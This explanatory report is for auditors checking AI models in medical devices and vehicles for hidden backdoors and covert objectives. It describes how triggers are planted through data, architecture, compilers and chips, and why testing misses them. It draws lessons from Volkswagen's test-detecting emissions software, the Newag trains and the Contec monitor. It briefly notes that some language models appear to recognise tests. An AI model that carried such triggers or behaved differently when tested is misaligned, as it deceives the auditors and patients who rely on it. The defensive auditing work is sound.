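# Auditing foreign-origin AI models in medical devices and vehicles for hidden behaviors

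## AI models inside devices, and what an auditor can examine

Many medical devices and cars now contain an AI model, a program whose behavior comes from numbers learned from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. The model may mark possible tumors on a medical scan or detect pedestrians in a car's camera feed. The hospital or carmaker that buys the product often did not build the model, and the company that did may be based in another country and subject to its laws. An auditor working for the buyer looks for hidden behaviors, which are things the model does that the supplier has not disclosed and that ordinary use does not reveal.

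Auditing a model for hidden behaviors is harder than quality control because the supplier may have arranged for the behavior not to show up in tests. Quality inspectors look for unintended mistakes, which tend to turn up with enough testing.

### How common the models are, and who supplies them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, put the total at 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 at the previous year's count. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them and cardiology for 154. None uses generative AI or a large language model, so the typical device uses a narrower model that classifies, measures or outlines. The true total is probably higher, because the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI terms in their public summaries. It warns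 in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive.

An auditor can learn little about hidden behavior from a device's authorization. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, under which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and needs no new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three devices had evaluations of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) found that for over 65% of devices, the summary submitted by the manufacturer either did not explain how the maker had assessed security or described an inadequate method.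 Some makers may have done more, since the published summaries leave out most of what an application can contain.

The list also names only the company that applied, not the origin of the model. Shanghai United Imaging Healthcare has ten entries between late April and late September 2025, most of them for scanners, and the Chinese firm Infervision has software for reading lung scans. Siemens appears both under its German name and as Siemens Shenzhen Magnetic Resonance. A familiar brand doesn't establish where the model inside a device came from, because manufacturers can also import models from third parties, as Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*.

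The clearest example of cross-border supply in cars is Momenta, a Suzhou company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving software. It says it works with 24 carmakers, including Mercedes-Benz, Toyota, Audi and Honda, and its software ships in 68 car models, up from eight in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Self-driving firm Momenta opens $752mn Hong Kong IPO*. Some of this business is with foreign brands inside China. 闫 (2026) reported in Xinhua's *China's smart-driving firms seek place in global cars* that a Mercedes-Benz GLE with a jointly developed system debuted at the Chengdu Motor Show in August 2026. Germany's motor transport authority had also approved Momenta's road tests of Level 4 vehicles, which need no human backup driver within set limits, according to the same story.

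Sales into Europe are at an earlier stage. Momenta will supply driver assistance for Jeep and Peugeot, both Stellantis brands (Leggett, 2026, *Momenta partners with DSAT to supply ADAS to Stellantis brands*). Four car models from a Stellantis joint venture in China are due from 2027, for Europe and other markets. Under that plan, Momenta will also help define what the system does and tune the chassis, according to Gasgoo's *Chinese Autonomous Driving in Europe* (2026), so its influence extends well beyond a single component. Another Chinese firm, Zhuoyu, has shown its software driving a Volkswagen ID. Buzz for 24.9 kilometers on European roads. Gasgoo acknowledges that it is unclear how much of this will lead to large orders.

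### Backdoors, triggers and covert objectives

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone deliberately put into a model and that a person who knows the trigger can set off. The trigger is the input or condition that activates the behavior, such as a pattern in an image, a phrase, a place, or a date. AI researchers also call a backdoor a trojan.

A lesion detector could find polyps in the bowel as well as any competing product, but report healthy tissue whenever a particular small square of pixels appears in the corner of the frame. A pedestrian detector could work on every street until a certain sticker appears on a lamp post, and then stop reporting people. Both devices would pass every ordinary test, because ordinary tests contain neither the square nor the sticker.

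A covert objective is a goal that a supplier trained into a model and did not disclose. It may have no trigger. A model that sorts scans by urgency could favor follow-up on the supplier's equipment in every borderline case, and a car's route planner could favor roads past sites that its maker wants to film. Because each output can be acceptable on its own, the auditor has to find a bias across thousands of outputs and then show that it has no innocent cause.

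Hidden behaviors often have innocent causes. TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, studied how to find backdoors in models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes weaknesses that models pick up from their training data without anyone planting them. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Inputs that exploit such a shortcut to set off wrong behavior are called natural triggers, and an outsider who discovers one can use it much as if it were a backdoor. An auditor who finds a trigger therefore can't conclude from it alone that someone put it there deliberately.

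### From training to the chip

One lesion detector is GI Genius, an endoscopy module whose maker sells the software and hardware together. Several parties handle a model like this before it reaches a patient, and each could add something to it.

Development starts with images from hospitals, in which doctors or contractors mark the lesions. Anyone who can alter a small share of those images or labels can train the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger is present. The attacker need not work for the supplier. Chase and colleagues describe how an intruder could tamper with the data in a cloud service that a manufacturer rents for training. The fault would then be present in every unit sold.

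The model supplier's engineers then choose an architecture, which is the arrangement of operations through which the data flows. They run a training program that adjusts the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. Engineers often start with a model that another party trained and adapt it. A dishonest engineer can put a backdoor in the weights, or in the architecture as an extra branch that does nothing until the trigger appears.

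A buyer who retrains a model to clean it may not remove a backdoor built into its architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers wiped a model's weights and retrained it on clean images. Afterward, a backdoor in the architecture still worked on 96.2% of inputs that contained the trigger, while a backdoor only in the weights worked on less than 2%.

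The trained model is usually too large or slow for a device, so the supplier or the device maker next compresses it by storing each weight with fewer digits and dropping the weights that matter least. The compressed file differs from the original, and whoever does the compression has an opportunity to make other changes to the weights.

A compiler then translates the model into machine instructions for one kind of processor. It goes through an intermediate representation, a graph of operations that lies between the engineers' definition of the model and the final instructions. The result, the compiled model, usually lacks the structure and labels that made the original readable. The company that makes the processor often supplies the compiler too, so a party with no part in the training gets to rewrite the model. Researchers have shown that this is a real opening. In a demonstration called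 ImpNet, which Childress and colleagues summarize, the compiler itself inserted the backdoor at the intermediate stage, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. An auditor could have read the training data, the original weights and the source code and found nothing, because at that point there was nothing to find. (Honest compilation also shifts a model's numerical results slightly, which can matter in its own right.)

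The compiled model runs on an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to run AI models fast on little power. Often one company designs the accelerator and another manufactures it. No analysis of the software would detect a malicious circuit in the accelerator, and Childress and colleagues warn that such a circuit could restore a backdoor that someone had already neutralized in the model.

Last, the device maker adds firmware, the stored software that runs the hardware. Firmware controls which images reach the model and what happens to its answers, so it can contain a hidden behavior even if the model is untouched. A few lines of code that discard the model's warning on a given date would do as much harm as a trojan in the weights and be far easier to write.

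A pedestrian detector takes the same route, but the work is split differently. A software supplier trains it, the carmaker fits it to the vehicle, and a chip company provides the processor and its tools. After the sale, over-the-air updates, which are sent wirelessly, can replace the model at any time. A system trained on Chinese roads needs adapting before it can drive elsewhere, so the version in a car in Munich may differ from the one in Chengdu. Medical models can also change after delivery. Chase and colleagues distinguish locked models, which stop learning before release, from adaptive ones, which keep learning from new data in use. An audit of an adaptive model's weights starts to go out of date once the hospital begins using the model.

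### What the auditor may get to see

How much of this route an auditor can check depends on what the supplier hands over, or what the auditor can extract.

| Access | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The device alone | Feeding it chosen inputs and recording the outputs; watching its network traffic | Any behavior whose trigger the auditor does not happen to try |
| Its firmware | Reading the code around the model; perhaps extracting the compiled model | What the compiled model computes, which is hard to reconstruct |
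| The model file with weights | Statistical checks on the weights; mathematical searches for triggers | Changes that compression, compilation or the chip introduced later |
| Training records | Tracing who supplied the data, the labels and any starting model | Whatever the supplier kept out of the records |
| Source code and build tools | Reading the program's logic; rebuilding it and comparing the result with the shipped file | What the weights do; tampering inside the build tools themselves |
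| The chip design | Comparing a manufactured chip with its plans | The model and all other software |

Judging a system only by its outputs, as in the top row, is black-box testing. Examining code, weights or circuits directly is white-box inspection.

The rows are not cumulative. A supplier can hand over a clean file of weights and ship devices that run a different one. Inspecting the file is useful only if the auditor can confirm that the device in use runs a model built from it. For ordinary software, the usual way to do this is a reproducible build, which lets an outsider turn the source code into exactly the file that shipped. For a model, the process must also cover compression and compilation.

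Buyers seldom have much of this. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organizations get models from vendors and public repositories, and often have little or no view of the training data. Even basic facts can be missing, and when Mitra and colleagues tabulated 15 authorized devices, they had to guess the type of algorithm in eight of them, including GI Genius.

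Even access to a model's architecture, which most buyers never get, does not guarantee that reviewers will find malicious changes. In a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious branch that the study's researchers had added to a model's architecture.

### Whether anyone has found a real one

There is little public evidence of a deliberate backdoor in an AI model inside a sold device. Childress and colleagues list real-world incidents to show that the danger is more than theoretical, but none involves a medical device or a vehicle. The incidents include a hijacked software package in test versions of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building models, and malware in models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Both are supply-chain attacks, but malware carried in a model file differs from a model that has learned to misbehave.

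The closest thing to a discovery of an architectural backdoor in a public model comes from Guardian, a scanner run by the security company Protect AI. In about six months, it scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The flags cover all kinds of problems, and some were for structures that resemble an architectural backdoor, including one in a publicly available file called SoccerTwos. No public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger these structures, so Childress and colleagues class them as suspicious and unconfirmed.

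The survey therefore contains no confirmed case, but this offers limited reassurance. It covered openly published models, and a supplier has little reason to publish the model inside a commercial scanner or car. A backdoor in use might also be mistaken for an ordinary error, such as a detector missing a tumor.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose an auditor who has only the device runs the obvious test, putting many scans with known correct answers through it and counting the errors, and finds none.

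If *n* random test scans produce no faults, an auditor can be 95% confident that the device's fault rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, 30,000 scans without a fault put the rate below about 1 in 10,000. This follows because a device with fault rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting *n* scans right in a row. When *p* is 3/*n*, that chance is close to e⁻³, or about 5%, and it is smaller for any higher fault rate.

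This is useful but takes a lot of specialist time. If a specialist needs five minutes to establish the right answer for each scan, 30,000 scans take 2,500 hours. The bound is also fairly loose, since a hospital that does 200 scans a day could still average one fault every 50 days. All real lesion detectors make some mistakes, so none would produce a clean run, and in practice the auditor would be looking for planted errors among ordinary ones.

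But the serious limit is that the calculation holds only for inputs drawn at random from the same pool as the test scans. A competent attacker picks a trigger that this pool does not contain. A detector with a backdoor and one without could give identical answers on all 30,000 scans and on the next 30 million. The formula would correctly bound how often each device fails in ordinary use, and a backdoor need not change that rate.

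An auditor cannot practically find the trigger by testing every possibility, even if the trigger is small. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels, each black or white, has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, about 18 billion billion. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all in one fixed position on one background image would take about 585 million years. Allowing for color, other positions, or a second condition such as a date would make the search longer still.

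An attacker rarely wants a trigger that exact, because a sticker on a lamp post has to work in rain and at dusk, from different distances and angles. The model must therefore respond to many similar patterns, which makes the trigger easier for an auditor to find. If the 8 by 8 patch still works with up to eight of its 64 pixels wrong, about 5.1 billion different patches set off the backdoor, or roughly one in every 3.6 billion possible patches. Random guessing at 1,000 tests a second would find one after about six weeks on average. An auditor who has the weights can do much better than guessing by calculating which small changes to an image change the output most. This search, called trigger inversion, also depends on the model responding to a range of similar patterns.

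The attacker chooses how wide the trigger is. If the trigger is a physical object seen by a car's camera, it must tolerate some variation. But a medical image often reaches the model as a digital file, and an attacker who can write to that file can set every pixel exactly. The ImpNet backdoor, for example, responds only to extremely specific binary patterns, and according to Childress and colleagues, nobody can reconstruct its trigger without reverse-engineering the compiled machine code. An auditor with only the device would again need 585 million years to find such a trigger.

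## Volkswagen's emissions software: a vehicle that recognized its test

For at least six years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software could tell an official emissions test from an ordinary drive. The cars stayed within the legal limits during a test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of polluting gases. The software consisted of ordinary program code and tables of numbers, with no AI model. Unlike a typical backdoor, which causes misbehavior only in rare circumstances, it let the cars pollute excessively nearly all the time and made them run cleanly only during a test.

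Regulators in the US and Europe measured emissions in a laboratory with the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main US schedule, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometers at an average of 34 km/h. Because the schedule is public, any laboratory can repeat the test, but manufacturers also know in advance how the car will be driven.

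### The measurements on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to study how European diesels sold in the US performed outside the laboratory. The ICCT paid about $69,387, roughly a third of the budget the team had proposed, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of emissions tests on three diesel cars. The team fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on highways, in city traffic and on mountain roads in California. California's vehicle testing laboratory also gave two of the cars the official test, which allows 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometer.

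| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on mountain roads |

The report does not name the cars, but the university identified A and B as Volkswagens in a September 2015 WVU Today article, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*.

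The team's data rule out several innocent explanations for this gap. None of the cars showed a fault code. Diesels usually emit the most NOx just after a cold start, and only the official laboratory test began with a cold engine, so the road figures should have been lower. The portable instruments were also accurate enough, measuring 0.015 g/km when Car B ran the official test, compared with 0.018 on the laboratory equipment. Car A did emit between 19% and 90% more NOx while it was burning soot out of its exhaust filter, but that increase is too small to explain a 15-fold gap.

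Car B was also driven nearly 4,000 kilometers between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its emissions averaged six times the limit on that trip, but stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. It could therefore have passed a single road test done only under those conditions.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating and limited their conclusions to the three cars. ICCT (2014) then combined their data with European measurements in a study of 15 diesel cars, covering 97 trips and 6,400 kilometers. Road measurements could show that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but not why. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen of evading its tests, and the company later admitted doing so.

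### How the software ruled out a test

*How They Did It* (2017), by Contag, Li and colleagues, gives the fullest public account of the mechanism. They studied an engine control unit, the computer that runs a car's engine, made by the German supplier Bosch. Bosch also wrote the software, and each carmaker adjusted it by setting constants for its own models. The researchers found no sign that carmakers wrote any of the code.

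US law uses the term "defeat device" for anything that weakens a car's emission controls under conditions expected in normal driving, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Contag and colleagues divide such a device into two parts. The first monitors the car and decides whether conditions rule out a test. If they do, the second changes how the engine runs. Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 had an early example. Laboratories at the time tested cars with the air conditioning off, so when a driver turned it on, the software could rule out a test and switch to a dirtier fuel mixture. General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

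Volkswagen's software treated the car as being under test until it detected evidence to the contrary, because mistaking ordinary driving for a test only made the car run clean for a while. The opposite mistake would have revealed the car's real emissions to the regulator.

Bosch's documentation calls the monitoring part the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. It switched on when the engine started if temperatures and air pressure were within set limits. In one version of the software, the coolant, fuel and oil each had to be between −50 and 140 °C, and the air pressure had to be at least 795 hectopascals. Almost any car would meet these conditions, since the pressure limit excludes only places above roughly 2,000 meters. The software then separated tests from ordinary driving by checking for conditions that could cancel test mode, such as a count of engine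 revolutions passing a set threshold.

The most precise of these conditions compared the car's progress with the official schedules, using the distance driven and the time since the car first passed a certain speed. For each schedule, the software stored two curves giving the shortest and longest distances that a car under test could have covered by a given time. If the car's distance fell outside these curves, the software ruled the schedule out and did not reconsider it. When it had ruled out every schedule, it left test mode. For example, a driver who keeps to 120 km/h covers the whole distance of FTP-75 in about nine minutes instead of 31, and so falls outside that schedule's curves early in the trip.

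Volkswagen's software had no such curves in 2006, five pairs in May 2007 and seven by 2009. A version for the Passat dated December 2014 had ten, and for the last three the software also checked the steering. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from center for over a second, the software ruled those three out. They were loose, and one fit ten official test cycles, so without another check they would have matched more ordinary driving as well. A car on rollers goes straight ahead, so steering is a good sign that a car is on a real road. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen by December 2014. The summary of a 2016 talk by Felix Domke, who co-wrote the paper, also mentions changes to the detection code during the EPA's investigation (Chaos Computer Club's *Software Defined Emissions*).

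The modifying part switched the engine between two sets of values, one for tests and one for the road. These values controlled fuel injection and how much exhaust the engine recirculated, among other things. Recirculating exhaust lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, short of the required 120,000.

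The Fiat 500X used a cruder method, a timer. Its catalyst traps NOx and needs regular purging, which uses extra fuel. The software contained two sets of rules for starting a purge, labeled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules could start a purge only in the first 1,600 seconds (just under 27 minutes) after the engine started, about as long as many official tests. After that the car purged less often. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a bench test, and strictly speaking a timer does not detect one. The company had not acknowledged a defeat device when the paper appeared.

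### Finding the code

Domke had already found the Volkswagen switch in his own car, a Sharan. In *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015), he describes buying a similar control unit on eBay for about 150 euros and extracting its code. He interpreted the code using a related version's symbol files, which list the names and locations of a program's variables. He also recorded about 50 variables a second from the Sharan. On a dynamometer, the car stopped dosing AdBlue, a urea fluid used to break down NOx, as soon as it departed from the official schedule. Domke cautions that the car did still dose AdBlue on the road, though he had not worked out how much less.

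For the 2017 paper, the team used Bosch's "function sheets", which set out the software's logic in block diagrams. One set runs to 8,771 pages. Bosch does not publish these sheets, but enthusiasts who modify engines had traded copies online. The team could not be sure the copies were authentic, so it checked key parts, including the acoustic condition, against the actual code. Many of the firmware files came from Volkswagen's official website for repair shops. Kirill Levchenko, who led the work in San Diego, said the evidence had been "right there in public view" (UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017)).

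Once they understood the device, the researchers wrote a program called CurveDiff to look for it in other firmware. Bosch's software has a standard function that reads a value off a stored curve. CurveDiff finds every use of this function and looks for pairs that take time as their input, read different curves and feed their results into one comparison, which checks whether the distance lies between them. It then extracts the curves and matches them against the official schedules.

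The team ran the program on 963 firmware images, which are complete copies of a control unit's software. It finished analyzing 924, taking less than two minutes per image on average, and flagged 406 as containing a defeat device. Of these, 333 had at least one active pair of curves, while the other 73 contained the checking code but no schedule to check. Because finding the monitoring code doesn't establish what it does to the engine, the team examined exhaust recirculation separately and confirmed that the acoustic condition affected the settings in 247 images.

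CurveDiff could do this only because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. It cannot find Fiat's timer, which has no curves. The researchers found the timer by reading the function sheet and the firmware. CurveDiff would miss other designs too. In a statement to the German parliament, Domke described an engine that ran clean only within ranges of load, speed, temperature and air pressure typical of the European test. Some ordinary driving could fall within all of these ranges, but in long-term observation it hardly ever did. Such an engine has no test schedule for a program to find.

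Even after someone has found suspicious code, proving what it is for takes further work. In *10 years of Dieselgate* (December 2025), Domke and Karsten Burger, an expert witness, look back on the examination of dozens of engine programs. The logic that had caught Domke's attention turned out "more often than not" to be what a court accepted as a defeat device, which implies that some of it did not. They also describe how hard it is to document such software in reports that stand up in court.

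Several Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after servicing at independent workshops. Newag attributed this to a "safety system", but 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one, according to RAILTARGET. One of the workshops, SPS, hired a group of security researchers called Dragon Sector, who reported hidden code that could disable a train at a particular place or on a set date, according to *Dziś rusza sprawa firmy kolejowej Newag przeciw hakerom z Dragon Sektor*, a repost of Polish news coverage. Newag (2025) rejects public statements by the "hackers" as untrue and misleading, and argues that unauthorized interference with control software endangers passengers. It has sued both SPS and the researchers for alleged defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). The copyright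 case, in which Newag wants almost six million złotys (about €1.4 million), opened in Warsaw on August 28, 2024. Woźniak reported in *Newag admits* that Newag concedes in that case that the researchers did not modify the trains' software. There appears to be no judgment yet.

### What carries over to AI models

An auditor can compare how a device containing an AI model behaves in the laboratory and in the field without access to its code. This works well against a device that behaves properly only under test, because almost any sample of ordinary use will contain the misbehavior. Three cars and a few routes were enough in California. Field data also helps because laboratory tests that find no faults limit the likely fault rate only for inputs like the ones tested. But it would do little to expose a lesion detector that fails only when a scan contains a particular square of pixels, since ordinary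 patients' scans don't contain that square.

Field performance is also harder to measure for a lesion detector than for a diesel car. An instrument in the trunk can measure NOx as the car drives, but finding the right answer for a scan may require a specialist's review or a biopsy. An auditor can check for some hidden behaviors without knowing the right answer. The hospital records the images the device receives in use and the outputs it produces, and the auditor later runs the same images through the same device on a test bench. If the outputs differ by more than numerical noise and the device has not been updated in between, something other than the image is affecting them, possibly the date, the location or a network connection. The check misses triggers inside the image because they are present in both runs.

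A difference in accuracy between the test and the field is much weaker evidence of hidden behavior. AI models often do worse in the field because the patients and scanners are different, so a detector that misses 6% of lesions in the laboratory and 9% in a hospital may have no hidden behavior. Changing one condition at a time gives stronger evidence. Domke's car was on the same rollers with the same engine, and its AdBlue dosing stopped when the speed schedule changed.

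The auditor should also vary the conditions that software could use to recognize a test. A medical device under test may receive thousands of scans without a pause, many from a public collection and with no patient details attached. A car's pedestrian detector may meet the same dummy at the same distance on the same proving ground. Small random changes to such a test will probably not be enough. Volkswagen's curves allowed for some deviation, and software that defaults to its test behavior until it detects ordinary use will keep that behavior through any test that roughly resembles a familiar one. The test should instead resemble ordinary use. For a medical device, scans should arrive at a hospital's pace, with plausible records and dates, and the buyer should choose scans unknown to the supplier. The Polish case shows that behavior can also depend on location, so the auditor should test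 the device away from the test bench as well.

CurveDiff's method of searching firmware does not transfer directly to neural networks. It worked because Volkswagen's test condition was explicit. The code called a known function, the curves were stored as numbers that matched published schedules, and leaked documents named the variables. A neural network that recognizes tests need not contain an explicit condition. It could learn from many small image features to treat public test scans differently from a hospital's own. That distinction would be spread over thousands of weights that the model also uses for its ordinary task, and no function sheet would describe it. The behavior can also arise unintentionally. A model that was trained on some of the test images will do better on the test than in use, and some language models generate text suggesting that they are being tested, although nobody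 programmed them to look for tests.

It is still worth searching the ordinary code around the model, where a hidden condition is as readable as Volkswagen's was. For instance, a device could store two sets of weights, one for tests and one for patients, much as Volkswagen's cars stored two sets of engine values. The weights might be unreadable, but the auditor could find the instruction that switches between the two sets.

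## The Contec CMS8000 patient monitor: backdoor or bad design

The CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays a patient's heart rhythm, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. Contec Medical Systems makes it in Qinhuangdao, China, and clinics and hospitals in the US and the European Union use it. On January 30, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FDA warned that its software contained a backdoor. Two groups of security researchers then studied the software and concluded that Contec had designed it badly, not maliciously. The dispute does not involve an AI model, but it is a good test of how much auditors can learn from a device's network traffic and firmware, and whether they can infer the developer's intent from the code.

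### What the agencies announced

CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a firmware function that connects to a fixed internet address, copies any files there and overwrites the monitor's own files with them. Whoever controlled that address could replace the monitor's programs and make it show false readings. According to public records, the address belonged to a university, not to a device maker or a hospital. The monitor also sent patient data to the same address in plain text.

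The FDA had authorized the monitor only for wired connections but knew that some units on sale had Wi-Fi or cellular, according to its *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025). Epsimed, a reseller in Miami, sold the monitor as the MN-120. The FDA knew of no injuries, deaths or security incidents. No patch existed yet, so the FDA told hospitals to disconnect the monitors from their networks and to stop using any that depended on remote monitoring.

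The same warning covered an ordinary programming error that might let anyone on the network run their own code on the monitor by sending it a malformed message. Nobody has suggested that Contec planted this error, but CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* rates it the most severe of the three flaws, at 9.8 out of 10, against 7.5 for the suspected backdoor and 5.9 for the data leak.

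### From network traffic to firmware

The investigation began when an anonymous researcher reported flaws in the monitor to CISA and included a recording of odd network traffic. Such a recording shows which addresses a device tries to reach, even if it gets no reply. If an address is outside the hospital and registered to someone with no part in patient care, an auditor can search the firmware for it.

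CISA had three firmware files to search: a partial copy of version 2.0.6 from the researcher, and two unreleased versions that Contec had sent as fixes. A hospital's auditor may have to extract the firmware from the device. *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* describes how the security company Claroty did this. Its researchers bought a monitor, checked that it worked, removed the memory chip from the circuit board and read its contents with a chip reader. They found an ordinary Linux file system in which one large program, named "monitor", handled most of the device's functions.

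A compiled program consists of machine instructions, but text inside it, such as an address or a system command, often remains readable. An auditor can search for the suspicious address, find the instructions that use it and run them through a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code. In the "monitor" program, CISA used this method to find a function that runs a short series of Linux commands. The function turns on the network connection, even if someone has disabled it, and opens a shared folder on the remote machine. If the folder contains a file with the expected name, the function copies everything in the folder over the monitor's own programs. It does not check where the files came from or record what it replaced.

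CISA also ran the monitor to see what its code did in practice. The team built an isolated network and gave one of its own machines the university's address. They entered a fake patient's details into the monitor and attached a blood pressure cuff, an oxygen sensor and heart electrodes. When the monitor started, it connected to the stand-in machine and immediately began streaming the patient's data. Without the stand-in, the team would have seen only failed connection attempts, because the monitor doesn't send data until something accepts its connection. CISA never observed an exchange with the real machine at the university's address.

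### The case for bad design

According to Claroty, the address was meant for a computer inside the hospital. Contec sells software for a central station, where staff can watch many monitors at once. Manuals from Contec and its resellers instruct hospitals to give the station's computer the address that CISA found in the firmware. In a hospital that followed these instructions, the monitors sent patient data to the hospital's own central station.

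On this account, Contec's mistake was choosing an address outside the blocks that internet standards reserve for private networks. Traffic to reserved addresses doesn't travel across the public internet. With the address Contec chose, if a hospital has no central station or has set up its network differently, the monitor's traffic can leave the building and go to whoever holds that address on the public internet.

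Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was booting, which an outsider could not do remotely. It checked the real address and found no file server there. Claroty called the function an insecure design and said it was unlikely to be part of a campaign to harvest patient data.

Claroty still considered the monitor insecure. At a conference in 2022, it had shown that a computer using the address could take over the monitor, fake a patient's vital signs or lock the device with ransomware. It now reported another flaw to CISA, a separate "update" program that tries to contact a fixed address when someone presses a button at a particular moment during startup.

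CISA added this flaw to its advisory on February 25, 2025, and rewrote its description of the original function. Its January fact sheet had described "automated connectivity" to the address. According to the new description, a user triggers the function by trying to update the monitor from its menu, and the function "could serve as a backdoor". CISA kept the word "backdoor" in the heading.

A second analysis supports Claroty's reading. Davila Loranca's *Healthcare Monitors at Risk Beyond a Backdoor* describes how a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks took the text visible in CISA's published screenshot and searched for it in VirusTotal, a large collection of files uploaded for virus checks. The team found a matching program that prints an error message when it can't connect to the shared folder, which would be odd in a function meant to stay secret. The address range belongs to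 China's education and research network, and it also appears in documents from two other makers, Mindray and Dräger, so Contec may have followed a bad convention that others shared. Contec did not respond to a reporter's request for comment, according to The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor*.

### Telling intent from carelessness

Much of CISA's evidence fits both a backdoor and bad design, so it does little to settle the question. CISA argued that the function was very unlikely to be an update mechanism, because it did not verify files, track versions or keep logs. A spy would leave those features out, but so might a careless engineer, and Contec's engineers had been careless before. In 2022, CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000* listed built-in passwords and leftover debugging code in the same monitor. CISA also pointed out that a bare IP address offers deniability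 because nobody has to register a domain name for it, but an engineer who expects the server to be in the same building has no reason to register one either.

The evidence for carelessness is stronger than the evidence for a deliberate backdoor. A supplier that wanted secret access would be unlikely to print the address in its manuals or to rely on someone at the bedside to start an update. But a careful attacker could disguise a backdoor as a mistake, so this isn't conclusive. The lack of a server at the address also proves little, since someone could set one up later.

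Part of the disagreement is over what "backdoor" means. The FDA defines a backdoor as hidden functionality that users are not told about and that can let unauthorized people bypass security controls. That definition doesn't require intent. Claroty replies that the function was not hidden because the address was in the manual. But the passages it cites are about the address of the central station, and hospital staff could read them without learning that the monitor would accept any program it found there. The unchecked copying therefore looks like a hidden behavior. It would be a backdoor in the stricter sense used here only if someone planted it deliberately, and the evidence for that is weak.

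There is stronger evidence of a deliberate backdoor in routers made by another Chinese company, ZBT. Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* reported in August 2026 on software that the security firm VulnCheck had found in 20 ZBT models. The software starts whenever the router does, contacts a fixed server and runs, with full privileges, any command it receives. Carelessness could explain the lack of security, but it doesn't explain why the software also disguises itself as a routine Linux process.

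Investigators would need evidence from outside the firmware to settle the Contec case. Hospital firewall records could show whether anything at the address ever responded and what it sent. Contec's development records could show who wrote the function and what instructions they had. Evidence that a server had sent altered programs to a few chosen hospitals would nearly prove intent, while an engineer's note about copying the address from another maker's manual would suggest bad design. No one has published evidence of either kind.

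### What a hospital should do

Contec's intent makes almost no difference to a hospital's immediate response. CISA, Claroty and Davila Loranca all recommend blocking the same range of 256 addresses if the monitors stay in use. An intruder on the hospital's network who takes over the address can replace the monitor's programs whether or not Contec intended this. Claroty argues that the lack of malice changes how urgent the problem is relative to a hospital's other security problems, but it still calls the repair a priority and recommends replacing the monitors unless Contec changes the firmware.

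Intent matters more for what the hospital does next. It can test a corrected version and keep using the device if the supplier was careless, but if the supplier was malicious, the hospital has reason to distrust the correction, inspect everything else it bought from that company and search its network for signs of an earlier intrusion.

One of Contec's early patches shows why a hospital should test a fix whether the flaw is a backdoor or bad design. In December 2024 the company sent CISA an unreleased version, 2.0.8, that no longer turned on the network connection at startup. But the suspect function was still there, and it could turn on the connection without the startup setting. The change would have looked like a fix to anyone who checked only the startup settings.

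### What has happened since

On May 14, 2025, the FDA classified the problem as a Class II recall, a category for products that may cause temporary harm or are unlikely to cause serious harm. In July it announced a patch from Contec that removes all networking. The patch stops the data leak and the remote copying, but hospitals that bought the monitors to use with a central station can no longer do so.

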